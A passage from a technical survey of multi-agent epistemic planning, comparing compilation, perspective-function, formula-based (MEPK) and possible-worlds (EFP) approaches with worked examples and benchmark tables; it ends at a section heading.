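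For a chain of d agents, this pattern needs one fact for each agent in the task and one for each level after the first, so the number of facts grows only linearly with depth. With five agents and depth 5, one goal would need nine facts. The translation stays small because it leaves out much of the logic that connects beliefs.

**Consequences of knowledge.** If agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows where the bowl is, agent 0 must also know where it is. The compiler treats the two facts as unrelated. The planner can therefore reach the goal with a single message about agent 1's knowledge, even though agent 0 still does not know where the bowl is.

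**Changes and ignorance.** None of the added actions removes knowledge, so if somebody took the bowl away after agent 1 had seen it on the table, agent 1 would still count as knowing that it is there. The planner also chooses whether an agent observes something, so it could satisfy a goal such as "agent 1 must not know" by leaving out the observation, even if agent 1 is standing next to the bowl.

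These gaps matter less for *EnactToM* than for a general planner, because the benchmark uses the translation to check that a task has a solution. When its developers inspected 50 tasks by hand, the depth of reasoning was valid in 49. But planning for goals that involve secrecy or deception, as in Grapevine, requires the missing connections.

The table compares the translations for five agents, one uncertain fact and depth 5, unless it gives another depth. It leaves out facts that everyone always knows.

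| What the translation stores | Exponential in | "Or" inside knowledge or belief | False belief | Fluents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted modal literals (RP-MEP) | depth | no | yes | 222,222 |
| Assumptions about the start (Kᵢ) | i, which must reach the width to capture every plan | about the initial state | no | single agent only |
| Initial states and who can tell them apart | number of uncertain facts | yes | no | 24 |
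| Visibility atoms | depth | only "knows whether" | no | at most 3,906 |
| True-belief and mere-belief atoms | depth, limited to 2 | only "whether" | yes, from unnoticed changes | 91 at depth 2 |
| Beliefs in the goal | nothing | no | no | 9 for one goal |

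## Can beliefs be computed during search instead of being written out beforehand?

Kominis and Geffner's encoding already derives knowledge during search, but it has to list every possible initial state in advance. In planning with perspectives, the planner stores only the physical situation, such as who is in which room, and calls a separate function whenever it has to check whether Ann knows something.

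Hu and colleagues proposed the method in a 2019 preprint and developed it in full in *Planning with Perspectives* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2022). Like Cooper and colleagues, they take Ann to know p if p is true and she sees whether it is. But they compute who sees what from the situation, whereas Cooper and colleagues store it as facts that the modeller has to update in every action.

### Calling a program from a planning problem

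Functional STRIPS, which Hector Geffner introduced in 2000, extends the classical planning language STRIPS. It represents states as variables with values, such as room(Ann) = 1, instead of true-or-false facts. It also lets conditions and effects call external functions written in an ordinary programming language such as C++.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with Pacman, the video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The action that moves Pacman calls one function to check whether the move is legal and another to compute where each ghost goes next. The ghosts' moves depend on their distance from Pacman, so writing them out as ordinary effects would be laborious. The planner receives only the functions' results.

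For epistemic planning, the external function takes a state and a formula and returns whether the formula holds there. The planner calls it when a goal, a precondition or the condition of an effect mentions knowledge, so it evaluates only formulas that come up during the search. Any planner that supports external functions can work this way, but the modeller has to make sure the functions are correct and always finish.

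### Perspective functions

A perspective function fᵢ takes a state s and returns the part of it that agent i can see. It must satisfy three conditions.

- fᵢ(s) is a subset of s. Agents see only actual values, so whatever they know is true.
- fᵢ(fᵢ(s)) = fᵢ(s). Agents see what they see.
- If s is a subset of s′, then fᵢ(s) is a subset of fᵢ(s′). Adding information to a state never makes an agent see less.

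Ann knows a statement if it is true in her perspective, f_Ann(s). To find out what Ann knows about Bob's knowledge, the program applies Bob's function to Ann's perspective, which gives f_Bob(f_Ann(s)).

Consider a corridor of three rooms, where agents see their own room and the ones next to it. Ann is in Room 1 and Bob is in Room 2. The lamp in Room 2 is on and the lamp in Room 3 is off, so the state is

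s = {room(Ann) = 1, room(Bob) = 2, lamp2 = on, lamp3 = off}.

The program checks "Ann knows that Bob knows that lamp 2 is on" as follows.

1. Ann sees Rooms 1 and 2, so f_Ann(s) contains everything except lamp3.
2. Bob sees all three rooms, so applying f_Bob to this smaller state removes nothing.
3. The result contains lamp2 = on, so the formula is true.

The answer is different for lamp 3. Bob knows that it is off, but step 1 removes the lamp, so Ann does not know that he knows.

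Each level of nesting adds one pass through the state, whose size stays fixed. A question of depth 5 takes five passes over at most four variables, whereas RP-MEP would create every literal up to depth 5 before the search. Hu and colleagues give the time for a query as the depth of nesting times the length of the formula. Formulas that no goal or action mentions require no computation.

Perspectives also give simple definitions of group knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of whatever its members would know if they pooled what they see, so the program takes the union of their perspectives. For common knowledge, it takes the intersection, applies each member's function to the result, intersects the outputs, and repeats until the set stops changing. The set can only shrink, so this takes at most as many rounds as there are variables. In the corridor, the process stops at once with lamp2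 = on in the set, so Ann and Bob have common knowledge that lamp 2 is on.

### Results for knowledge

A perspective function shows what agents see now, but in Corridor and Grapevine they must also remember what they heard. Hu and colleagues therefore gave the planner one extra true-or-false variable for each formula in the goal. When an agent speaks, the planner evaluates each of these formulas and sets the variables of those that hold to true. The published action never sets them back to false. The planner stores only the knowledge that the goal mentions.

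They compared this with RP-MEP on problems whose goals need only knowledge.

| Problem | Agents | Depth | Goal conditions | States generated, perspectives | Time (s), perspectives | States generated, RP-MEP | Time (s), RP-MEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.002 | 21 | 0.18 |
| Corridor | 8 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 0.009 | 21 | 15.7 |
| Corridor | 3 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 0.003 | 21 | 29.5 |
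| Grapevine | 4 | 3 | 8 | 270 | 0.138 | 14 | 30.7 |
| Grapevine | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1,068 | 0.171 | 2,002 | 3.8 |
| Grapevine | 8 | 2 | 8 | 1,068 | 0.269 | 4,371 | 228.1 |
| Grapevine | 8 | 3 | 8 | 1,068 | 0.466 | – | over 10 minutes |

With eight agents in Grapevine, going from depth 1 to depth 3 less than tripled the time. The comparison somewhat favours perspectives, because RP-MEP also accounts for lies and false beliefs, which these problems do not contain. The journal article also gives the same RP-MEP times as the 2019 preprint, although it describes a different machine. Neither point could explain why the times differ by a factor of several hundred.

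The comparison is closer on the gossip problem. What a caller can pass on depends on earlier calls, so the physical state is not enough to determine it. Hu and colleagues first stored every piece of nested knowledge in the state, but this ran out of memory with three agents at depth 3. They then stored only the sequence of calls and had the external function replay it, tracking the knowledge relevant to the goal. They compared this with Cooper and colleagues' program, which compiles gossip problems into classical planning, and ran both with the same planner.

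With five agents, depth 5 and a single goal condition, planning with perspectives took 8 seconds and the compiled version took 451. When the goal covered everyone's knowledge of everyone's knowledge down to depth 5 (15,625 conditions), perspectives took 559 seconds and the compiled version 60. The plan found with perspectives was shorter, with 15 calls instead of 32. Computing knowledge on demand therefore saves the most time when the goal mentions few beliefs. The advantage disappears when the goal mentions nearly all of them, because the planner has to evaluate them repeatedly.

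**Cameras and social networks.** Two further domains test what perspective functions can express, without comparing the results to another planner's. The first is based on a logic of surveillance cameras by Gasquet, Goranko and Schwarzentruber. Two cameras stand on a plane, and each sees whatever lies within a 90-degree angle. The perspective function checks this with a line of trigonometry, which would be hard to express as a list of facts. One goal was for the first camera to see an object without knowing that the second camera sees this. The planner found a seven-step plan in one second. To show that a goal was impossible, it generated 605,160 states in 87 seconds.

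In the second domain, five people use a social network where each can read their own page and their friends' pages. The goal was for one person to learn a three-part secret that nobody else learns in full. The planner posted each part on a different page, choosing the pages so that everyone else would miss at least one part. The planner took 5.8 seconds, almost all of it in the external functions.

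### From knowledge to belief

A perspective contains only actual values, so an agent can lack information but cannot hold a false belief. *Planning with Multi-agent Belief Using Justified Perspectives* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2023) removes this limit by modeling agents who believe that a variable still has the value they last saw, unless they have evidence that it has changed.

The function that returns what an agent sees in one state is now called the observation function. The new perspective function takes the whole history of states and returns the agent's version of that history. It works in two steps for each variable at each point in time.

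1. It finds the latest time at which the agent saw the variable.
2. It looks up the value at that time. With nested belief, the history is another agent's version and may have no value there. The function then uses the last value before that time, or if there is none, the first one after it.

Suppose a coin lies heads up in a box. Ann and Bob can each look into the box, and each always sees whether the other is looking. Something else can flip the coin, and only an agent looking into the box notices. Ann looks and turns away, then Bob looks, and the coin flips while he is watching.

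| Time | What has just happened | Coin | Ann believes | Bob believes | Bob believes that Ann believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | heads | – | – | – |
| 1 | Ann looks | heads | heads | – | – |
| 2 | Ann turns away | heads | heads | – | – |
| 3 | Bob looks | heads | heads | heads | heads |
| 4 | the coin flips | tails | heads | tails | heads |

At time 4, Ann wrongly believes the coin is heads up. She last saw it at time 1, when it showed heads, and nothing since has suggested otherwise. Bob correctly believes that the coin shows tails and that Ann thinks it shows heads. To work out what Bob thinks Ann believes, the function first finds when she last looked, which was time 1. Bob's history has no value for the coin at time 1 or earlier, so the function uses the first later value, which is heads at time 3.

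The same step solves the envelope problem that RP-MEP gets wrong. When Bob reads "yes" after watching Alice look, the function applies that value to the earlier moment when she looked, so he believes that she believes the answer is yes.

Carrying a value back can also give a wrong answer. If the coin had flipped after Ann turned away but before Bob looked, Bob would have seen tails and concluded that Ann believes tails, when she believes heads. A possible-worlds model could instead represent Bob as unsure what Ann saw. Hu and colleagues concede that no rule for retrieving values can handle every case. Their alternatives include searching forwards first, choosing the value closest in time, and letting agents forget after a number of steps.

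They prove that their beliefs have the KD45 properties. They do not prove that the beliefs are correct in any further sense, because there is no independent definition of justified belief to compare them with.

*Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, a later paper, restates the definition and adds a check for evidence of change. Suppose Ann last saw Bob in Room 2, then walks into Room 2 and he is not there. She would see him if he were there, so the function discards the last-seen value and Ann has no belief about where he is.

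### Results for belief

For the tests, Hu and colleagues wrote a simple planner in Python. It uses breadth-first search, which examines all shorter plans before longer ones and does not estimate the distance to the goal. They again compared their approach with RP-MEP, on Muise and colleagues' own problems, which include false beliefs.

| Problem | Agents | Depth | Goal conditions | States generated, perspectives | Time (s), perspectives | States generated, RP-MEP | Time (s), RP-MEP |
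|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 1 | 2 | 575 | 0.3 | 34 | 0.2 |
| Corridor | 5 | 5 | 2 | 575 | 0.5 | 36 | 1,348.8 |
| Corridor | 7 | 5 | 2 | 575 | 0.8 | – | no result |
| Grapevine | 4 | 1 | 2 | 364 | 5.4 | 79 | 0.8 |
| Grapevine | 4 | 2 | 4 | 220,022 | 5,707.9 | 130 | 9.7 |
| Grapevine | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1,114 | 114.4 | 186 | 182.4 |
| Grapevine | 8 | 2 | 4 | – | over 100 minutes | 344 | 329.2 |

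In Corridor, the time barely changes with depth, as in the earlier experiments. In Grapevine, RP-MEP is faster on six of the eight problems, often by a wide margin. Perspectives are faster on the two problems with depth 2 and two goal conditions, taking 6.6 seconds against RP-MEP's 9.6 with four agents, and 114.4 seconds against 182.4 with eight. The eight-agent comparison is doubtful because the paper lists a search time of 340.4 seconds for RP-MEP, which is longer than its total time.

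Grapevine is harder for this planner partly because agents can only share secrets they believe, so the planner has to evaluate beliefs for every possible act of sharing as well as for the goal. In the problem with 220,022 states, it called the external function over a million times, at about 5 milliseconds per call. The number of states is the larger difficulty, and the planner can't derive a heuristic from the part of the problem about belief because the external function hides it.

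### Group belief

Common belief is common knowledge without the requirement that it be true. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* shows why it is too narrow to extend justified belief to groups by defining common belief as what a group once commonly knew and has not seen change.

A box contains the number 2. Ann looks and turns away, somebody secretly subtracts 1, and then Bob looks and sees 1. They never look at the same time, so they never have common knowledge of anything about the number, but each saw the other look. Ann believes that the number is 2 and that Bob believes it is 2. Bob believes that it is 1 and that Ann believes it is 1. Their more deeply nested beliefs also involve only the values 1 and 2, so Ann and Bob have a common belief that the number is less than 3.

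To compute common belief, the program collects the perspective of every group member, then every member's perspective on each of those perspectives, and continues until the collection stops changing. A formula is common belief if it is true in every perspective in the final collection. In the worst case, the number of rounds is exponential in the number of variables times the length of the history. For three variables and five states, the bound is 2¹⁵ = 32,768 rounds. In the experiments, no calculation needed more than 5 rounds, and the averages were between 1.65 and 3.5.

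Distributed belief pools the beliefs of a group, whose members can disagree. This approach resolves disagreements by using the most recent observation by anyone in the group. Ann and Bob together believe that the number is 1, because Bob looked last.

No other planner handles these goals, so the experiments include no comparison with other planners. In the number problem, the planner took 0.12 seconds to find a four-step plan after which Ann believes it is common belief that the number is 2, while Bob believes it is common belief that the number is 1. The hardest Grapevine goal was for all four agents to believe that all of them believe a secret, without this being common belief. It needed a six-step plan, 8,997 states and 152 seconds.

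### Predicting changes nobody saw

All these versions assume that an unobserved variable keeps its value. This suits a coin in a box but not a falling object or moving target. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (Hu, Li and Xu, 2026) lets agents use their past observations to predict how a variable changes. For example, an agent that has seen a target at position 2 and one step later at position 4 could expect it at position 6 after the next step, whereas under the earlier model it would go on believing 4. The prediction can be wrong, for instance if the target turns round while nobody is watching, and the agent then has a false belief.

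The beliefs still have the KD45 properties, and Hu and colleagues prove that the model is as efficient as the earlier ones. They tested it on a version of Grapevine in which agents reason about each other's beliefs about changing values, a problem the previous planners could not handle.

### What perspectives leave out

A perspective either gives a variable's value or omits the variable. Suppose Bolander's father knows that his parcel is at office 1 or office 2 but not which. His perspective omits the parcel's location, but the planner still has to decide whether he knows that it is at office 1 or office 2.

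Hu and colleagues describe two ways to evaluate such formulas. The complete method fills in the missing variable with each possible value. If the offices are the only possible locations, the formula is true for every value, so the father knows it. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of missing variables. The fast method, which their planners use, treats statements about missing variables as unknown. Since "office 1" and "office 2" are both unknown, "office 1 or office 2" is unknown too, and the father does not count as knowing it.

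They prove that the two methods agree on logically separable formulas, whose parts have no hidden joint consequences, and argue that these formulas cover what ordinary planning languages can express. The methods may agree on less than that. In the number example, Bob sees Ann look into the box but does not see the number. The complete method would count him as knowing that Ann sees it, since she would see it whatever it was. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* reports that the fast method gives the opposite answer, because the number is missing from Bob's perspective. For belief, the planner avoids the problem by keeping an entry for every variable, marked "no value" if the agent has never seen it. Bob then believes that Ann sees the number.

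Neither method lets an agent rule out values one at a time. In the muddy children puzzle, the children learn from each round without an answer that the minimum number of muddy children is one higher. A single variable for that number cannot record this. Hu and colleagues suggest a separate variable for each possible number, and the perspective function removes a variable once the agent has ruled out its number. Similarly, a state can represent a possible-worlds model with one variable per world, but the state then grows as large as the model.

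Agents in these models believe what they have seen or heard, and they do not reason about why others act as they do. In the 2023 version of Grapevine, a lie changes the value that listeners hear, and each listener adopts the latest value. The four-step deception that RP-MEP found would therefore fail, because Ann, who has already heard the truth, would believe Cara's lie instead of ignoring it. A modeller could write a function that makes agents keep firm beliefs, but this would change the rule for belief. Hu and colleagues would like to add argument as another source of belief.

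A planner that reasons about belief needs every state since the start, while one that reasons only about knowledge needs just the current state. Hu and colleagues give a bound for a belief query that is proportional to the depth, the square of the number of variables and the cube of the length of the history, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by eight. In one camera problem from the 2023 tests, 683 queries of depth 3 took 178 seconds, or about a quarter of a second each. Queries in the 2022 camera problems took well under a millisecond, but part of the difference is that the 2022 functions were written in C++ and the 2023 ones in Python.

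Histories also make it harder to discard repeated states. In the coin example, the physical state is the same at time 2 as at time 0, but by then Ann has a belief about the coin. A classical planner would drop the later state as a duplicate and never find the plan. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* suggests that planning with histories may need new search algorithms for this reason.

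The modeller has to write a perspective function for each domain and understand how actions affect knowledge. Hu and colleagues reply that every method has to describe this somewhere, either in the effects of the actions or in the fixed assumptions of an epistemic planning language. The modeller can also start from a general function that reproduces an existing approach, such as Cooper and colleagues' visibility atoms. These points are convincing where a simple rule determines who sees what, as in a corridor or a field of cameras. They are weaker for gossip problems, where the function has to replay every call and the modeller ends up programming much of the epistemic reasoning by hand.

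## Can a planner store beliefs as formulas and update them directly?

A formula can represent the belief that a parcel is at office 1 or office 2, which a perspective cannot. Huang and colleagues presented the planner MEPK in 2017, and Wan, Fang and Liu (2021) extended it in a journal article with the same title. MEPK's state is a single formula of KD45 logic, which describes what an outside observer, who directs all the agents, believes about the world and the agents' beliefs.

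In MEPK, preconditions, effects and goals can be any formulas that don't use common knowledge. To carry out an action, MEPK combines the state with the formula for the action's effect. It doesn't need a list of possible beliefs in advance, and a belief that no formula mentions takes up no space. With five agents and depth 5, the state in which Ann believes p is the formula Bel(Ann, p), whereas RP-MEP needs 222,222 fluents. But MEPK has to reason about formulas at every step of the search, so it keeps them in a form that makes this reasoning easier.

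### The normal form

The form uses an operator that lists an agent's possibilities. Cover(Ann, {φ, ψ}) means that every world Ann considers possible satisfies φ or ψ, and that each formula holds in at least one of those worlds. It abbreviates "Bel(Ann, φ or ψ) and Pos(Ann, φ) and Pos(Ann, ψ)".

An alternating cover disjunctive formula (ACDF) is one or more alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative combines a statement about plain facts with at most one Cover per agent, and the members of a Cover are themselves ACDFs. "Alternating" means that an agent's Cover never appears directly inside another Cover of the same agent.

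Ann's initial belief in Grapevine, which RP-MEP cannot express, shows how the conversion works. Ann believes that Cara is right about her own secret, but considers both p and ¬p possible. Let A stand for "p and Bel(Cara, p)" and B for "¬p and Bel(Cara, ¬p)". The formula is then

Bel(Ann, A or B) and Pos(Ann, p) and Pos(Ann, ¬p).

1. A general rule turns a belief ψ and several possibilities into one Cover, which contains ψ itself and each possibility combined with ψ. This gives Cover(Ann, {A or B, (A or B) and p, (A or B) and ¬p}).
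2. Since B contradicts p, "(A or B) and p" reduces to A. In the same way, the last member reduces to B, which leaves Cover(Ann, {A or B, A, B}).
3. Inside A and B, Bel(Cara, p) becomes Cover(Cara, {p}), and Bel(Cara, ¬p) becomes Cover(Cara, {¬p}).

The form makes contradictions easy to find. An alternative is consistent if its plain part is consistent and every member of every Cover is consistent, so a program can check each member separately.

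The conversion can make a formula much longer. Wan, Fang and Liu show that the result is at most exponentially longer than the original. However, the bound becomes doubly exponential in the number of places where an agent's operator appears directly inside another operator of the same agent, as in "Ann believes that Ann believes p". Modellers can usually avoid writing such formulas.

Some exponential growth is unavoidable. If Ann knows whether each of ten independent secrets is true, the formula needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 alternatives, one for each combination of answers. But ten facts about which the observer knows nothing take no space in the formula, while Kominis and Geffner's translation needs 1,024 initial states for them.

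### Testing goals and recognising earlier states

A state satisfies a goal or precondition exactly when it contradicts the negation, so MEPK converts each negation into normal form once, before the search, and checks states against it. Suppose the state is Cover(Ann, {p}) and the goal is Bel(Ann, p). The negated goal is Cover(Ann, {true, ¬p}). Its member ¬p contradicts p, the only member of the state's Cover, so the goal holds.

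The planner also needs to recognise states it has already visited, which requires testing whether two ACDFs are equivalent. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for this unless P = NP, because even for plain facts the test would have to determine whether a long "or" of alternatives is always true.

MEPK therefore uses a stricter relation, strong entailment. One formula strongly entails another only if each of its alternatives strongly entails a single alternative of the other, and likewise for the members of each Cover. Two formulas count as the same state if each strongly entails the other.

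The stricter test can miss equivalences, as the Grapevine formula shows. Cover(Ann, {A or B, A, B}) is equivalent to Cover(Ann, {A, B}), because the member "A or B" adds nothing. But the test treats them as different, because "A or B" strongly entails neither A nor B. MEPK may then explore the same situation twice. It never merges states that differ, because strong entailment implies ordinary entailment.

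The 2017 paper states that the test takes polynomial time, while the 2021 article gives a bound that doubles with each level of depth. The bound doubles because the test compares the same pairs of members twice, once in each of two conditions. Storing the result of each comparison would avoid the repetition, so polynomial time is achievable.

### Other normal forms

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Compilation in Multi-Agent Epistemic Logics*, compared four normal forms by their length and by which operations take polynomial time. Of the two new forms, the separability-based disjunctive form gives each agent one belief and a list of possibilities that each entail it, so that no consequence depends on several parts together. The conjunctive form is its dual, with "and" and "or" exchanged. The prime implicate form, also in the comparison, lists the strongest "or" statements that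 follow from a formula.

| Normal form | Worst-case growth | Consistency test | Goal test | Adding information with "and" | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover disjunctive | exponential | fast | fast | fast | slow |
| Separability-based disjunctive | exponential | fast | fast | fast | slow |
| Separability-based conjunctive | exponential | slow | slow | fast | slow |
| Prime implicate | doubly exponential | fast | fast | slow | fast |

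The fast goal tests assume that the goal is in a suitable form, and the results for the separability-based disjunctive form also depend on how that form represents plain facts. The prime implicate form would make MEPK's test for earlier states exact, but it has no fast way to add what an agent has just observed.

Fang and colleagues recommend the separability-based disjunctive form for planning because it can be exponentially shorter than the cover form. In their example, p or q holds, an agent believes this, the agent believes that it believes this, and so on. The cover form has to split "p or q" at every level, which produces 1,024 copies of the innermost statement at depth 10. MEPK's version of the cover form avoids this particular problem because its propositional parts can contain "or", so it doesn't have to split "p or q".

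These results are for a logic in which agents need not have consistent beliefs or know their own beliefs. Most of the results still hold when properties 4 and 5 are added and the formulas alternate between agents, but Fang and colleagues leave KD45 and a planner based on their form to future work.

### Revision and update

Revision changes a belief to fit new information about a world that has stayed the same, and update changes it to fit a change in the world. Suppose Ann believes that exactly one of lamps 2 and 3 is on.

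- **Revision.** Ann learns that lamp 2 is on. Her earlier belief still applies, so she concludes that lamp 3 is off.
- **Update.** Ann sees somebody make sure that lamp 2 is on. If it was on before, lamp 3 is still off. If lamp 3 was the one that was on, both are on now. She no longer has a belief about lamp 3.

Revision keeps the cases that fit the new information and are closest to the old belief as a whole. Update finds the closest such cases separately for each possibility in the old belief. For nested beliefs, MEPK applies the same operations inside the belief operators. Revising Bel(Bob, Bel(Ann, φ)) with Bel(Bob, Bel(Ann, ψ)) means revising φ with ψ when both are about plain facts.

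MEPK uses update for physical actions and revision for sensing. The choice for communication is less clear. The 2017 version used update and the 2021 version uses revision, although Wan, Fang and Liu acknowledge arguments for update and for a mixture of both.

The choice between revision and update can change the result. Suppose the observer believes that exactly one of Ann and Bob believes p, and Cara then tells Ann p. With revision, the observer concludes that Ann was the one who already believed p, and that Bob does not. Update correctly leaves open whether Bob believes p, since telling Ann something gives no information about Bob.

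A modeller can avoid the error by making the effect apply only if Ann does not already believe p. When a state does not determine whether a condition holds, MEPK splits the state into one case where the condition holds and one where it does not, and applies the effect only in the first. With n undetermined conditions, this can produce 2ⁿ cases, but in the published test problems the states usually determined whether every condition held.

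### When is a revision correct?

Wan, Fang and Liu prove that the result of a revision is consistent and entails the new information, provided that the formulas and all their alternatives are consistent. If the new information is compatible with the old state, revision just adds it. They also prove that their operators make the smallest possible change, but only for formulas in which "or" joins only plain facts and each Cover has a single member. Such formulas can express that Ann believes that Bob believes "p or q", but not that Ann believes that Cara knows whether p. Wan, Fang and Liu have no general definition of the correct result for other formulas, and they argue that ease of computation matters more than minimal change for nested beliefs.

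One alternative is to judge an operator by postulates, general conditions that any reasonable revision should satisfy. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, by Thielscher and Son (2026), adapts the classical single-agent postulates to several agents. One requires that the agent believe the new information after the revision. Two others together require that, if the new information is compatible with the agent's beliefs, the agent then believe exactly what follows from its old beliefs and the new information combined. They study possible-worlds models rather than formulas, but the conditions also make sense for MEPK.

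The postulates rule out only some errors. For example, one operator satisfies all the postulates for a single revision, but when an agent learns something that contradicts its beliefs, the operator erases every agent's beliefs about plain facts. Only that agent's new belief and its consequences remain.

Thielscher and Son also describe another operator, which changes each world the agent considers possible separately, as an update does. They state that it satisfies all their postulates, including those for repeated revisions, if the single-agent operator it uses satisfies the classical postulates. This does not seem to hold in general, because in the lamp example the operator would leave Ann undecided about lamp 3, although the postulates require her to conclude that it is off. MEPK's revision handles this case correctly.

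The new postulates cover only beliefs about plain facts. Thielscher and Son leave nested beliefs to future work, so the postulates can't be used to test how MEPK revises nested beliefs, the part of its revision that most needs testing.

### Plans that branch

MEPK's plans can depend on what the agents observe. In one example from Huang and colleagues, Ann and Bob are in the middle of three rooms, and two boxes are somewhere in the outer rooms. Ann has to find out where box 1 is, and Bob where box 2 is. The plan begins with Ann walking to Room 1 and looking for box 1.

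- If box 1 is there, Bob walks to Room 3 and looks for box 2. If he does not find it, it must be in Room 1.
- If box 1 is not there, Ann infers that it is in Room 3. She looks for box 2 in Room 1 and tells Bob whether it is there.

These inferences work because the problem includes, as permanent common knowledge, the fact that each box is in exactly one room. A plan is a solution if every branch reaches the goal. MEPK ignores branches in which an observation contradicts established facts. It does not do the same for observations of beliefs, so a plan may include a branch in which Ann learns that Bob believes p and, immediately afterwards, that he does not.

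MEPK's language cannot express common knowledge that arises during a plan. After Cara tells Ann a secret, for instance, the modeller has to write out "Ann believes p", "Cara believes that Ann believes p" and so on up to a chosen depth. In *Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning with Common Knowledge*, Liu and Liu (2018) extended the normal form and the belief-change operators to remove this restriction. Their planner, MEPC, solved several problems that depend on common knowledge.

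### What the experiments measured

The times below are from the 2021 article and were measured on a 3.6 GHz computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. Wan, Fang and Liu ran MEPK with breadth-first search and with a heuristic that compares each state to the negated goal.

| Problem | Agents | Depth | Actions | States searched, breadth-first | Time (s), breadth-first | Time (s), heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
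| Assembly line | 2 | 2 | 6 | 32 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Assembly line | 2 | 7 | 6 | 32 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Assembly line | 2 | 10 | 6 | 32 | 5.53 | 6.62 |
| Corridor, 4 rooms | 3 | 4 | 4 | 26 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Grapevine, 2 rooms | 4 | 4 | 56 | 22 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Hexa | 4 | 1 | 48 | 42 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hexa | 5 | 1 | 100 | 1,670 | 9.69 | no result |
| Gossip | 4 | 2 | 24 | 133 | 1.84 | 0.20 |
| Gossip | 5 | 2 | 120 | no result | no result | 1.10 |
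| 2 boxes, 4 rooms | 2 | 1 | 28 | 263 | 22.56 | 1.73 |
| 3 boxes, 4 rooms | 2 | 1 | 36 | 263 | 257.14 | 23.67 |
| 4 boxes, 4 rooms | 2 | 1 | 44 | no result | no result | 514.31 |

In the assembly-line problem, two agents each make a part of a product and decide whether to assemble it or start again. The number of states stays at 32, but the time grows by a factor of about 2.5 per level from depth 7 to depth 10. By comparison, RP-MEP would need over 11 million fluents for the problem at depth 10.

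Hexa is a card game in which players ask each other about their cards. Going from four players to five doubles the number of possible questions and multiplies the number of states searched by 40.

The box problems are hard for a different reason. With the heuristic, MEPK searches 45 states whether there are two, three or four boxes, but the time rises about 300-fold from two boxes to four. Much of the increase probably comes from the statement that every box and agent is in exactly one room. Written as a list of alternatives, as in the three-room example, this statement has 4⁴ = 256 entries for two boxes and 4⁶ = 4,096 for four, and MEPK has to take the list into account whenever it changes a belief.

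## Can a planner search over possible-worlds models directly?

MEPK stores a formula describing the agents' beliefs. A planner can instead store a possible-worlds model, so that each node of the search tree is a graph with one world marked as actual. To expand a node, the planner finds the actions whose preconditions hold at the actual world, applies the product update for each, and puts the resulting models in a queue. It tests the goal by following the graph's arrows, which needs no preparation even for goals with deep nesting or with "or" inside a belief.

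### EFP and its action language

*EFP and PG-EFP* (Le, Fabiano and colleagues, 2018) presents the Epistemic Forward Planner (EFP), which searches breadth-first over possible-worlds models. PG-EFP adds a heuristic, which the next section covers.

EFP generates event models from short statements in mA*, an action language by Chitta Baral and colleagues. This saves the modeller from writing them by hand, which would be laborious because the event model for "Ann opens the box" depends on who is watching at that moment. mA* has three types of action.

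| Type | Form of the statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the world | action *causes* fact, if condition | Opening the box causes it to be open |
| Sensing | action *determines* fact | Peeking into the box determines which side of the coin is up |
| Announcing | action *announces* fact | Calling out "tails" announces that the coin shows tails |

Further statements specify who notices an action. Agents who *observe* it learn what happened, including the result. Agents who are only *aware of* it know it is happening but do not learn the result. All other agents are oblivious and assume nothing has happened. These statements can depend only on plain facts, such as who is looking at the box, whereas preconditions can mention beliefs. Whenever an action is possible, EFP works out the three groups and builds the matching event model.

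Le and colleagues illustrate this with a coin in a locked box. Three agents, here called Ann, Bob and Cara, do not know which side of the coin is up. Ann has the only key, and she and Cara are looking at the box while Bob is not. Ann wants to find out which side is up and let Bob know that she has found out, without Cara noticing. The plan is to distract Cara, signal to Bob to look, open the box and peek inside. The table shows how the model grows if everyone notices the distracting and the signalling.

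| Action | Observes | Aware | Oblivious | Worlds after the update | Worlds reachable from the actual one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Distract Cara | all | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Signal to Bob | all | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Open the box | Ann, Bob | – | Cara | 4 | 4 |
| Peek inside | Ann | Bob | Cara | 6 | 4 |

Opening the box doubles the number of worlds, because the model must include two worlds where the box is open and two where it is still closed, as Cara believes. Peeking adds two worlds that no chain of arrows from the actual world reaches, so a planner can delete them. Afterward, Ann knows that the coin shows tails, and Bob knows that she knows which side is up but doesn't know it himself. In every world Cara considers possible, the box is closed and Ann doesn't know which side is up.

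Le and colleagues write that RP-MEP and MEPK cannot express the puzzle because the agents have common knowledge of how the box works. In a possible-worlds model, a group has common knowledge of a statement if the statement is true in every world reachable through any chain of the group's arrows, so a simple graph search can check it. The size of the model also does not depend on nesting depth.

EFP still restricts how the modeller describes the initial situation and what agents can announce. The initial description can contain only plain facts and statements of common knowledge that an agent knows a plain formula, knows whether it is true, or does not know whether it is true. These forms guarantee a single finite initial model, up to redundant worlds, but they exclude false beliefs at the start. An announcement can only be about a plain fact, so Ann cannot announce that she does not know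 whether p is true. In *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, Fabiano (2019) aimed to support announcements about beliefs in a successor to mA*.

Correcting false beliefs also needs special treatment. Suppose Bob wrongly believes ¬p and Cara announces p to everyone. The only worlds Bob considers possible are ones where p is false, and the product update deletes them. He then considers no world possible and so believes everything. To avoid this, EFP uses a method by Jan van Eijck that removes such false beliefs from the model before applying the update.

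### Merging redundant worlds

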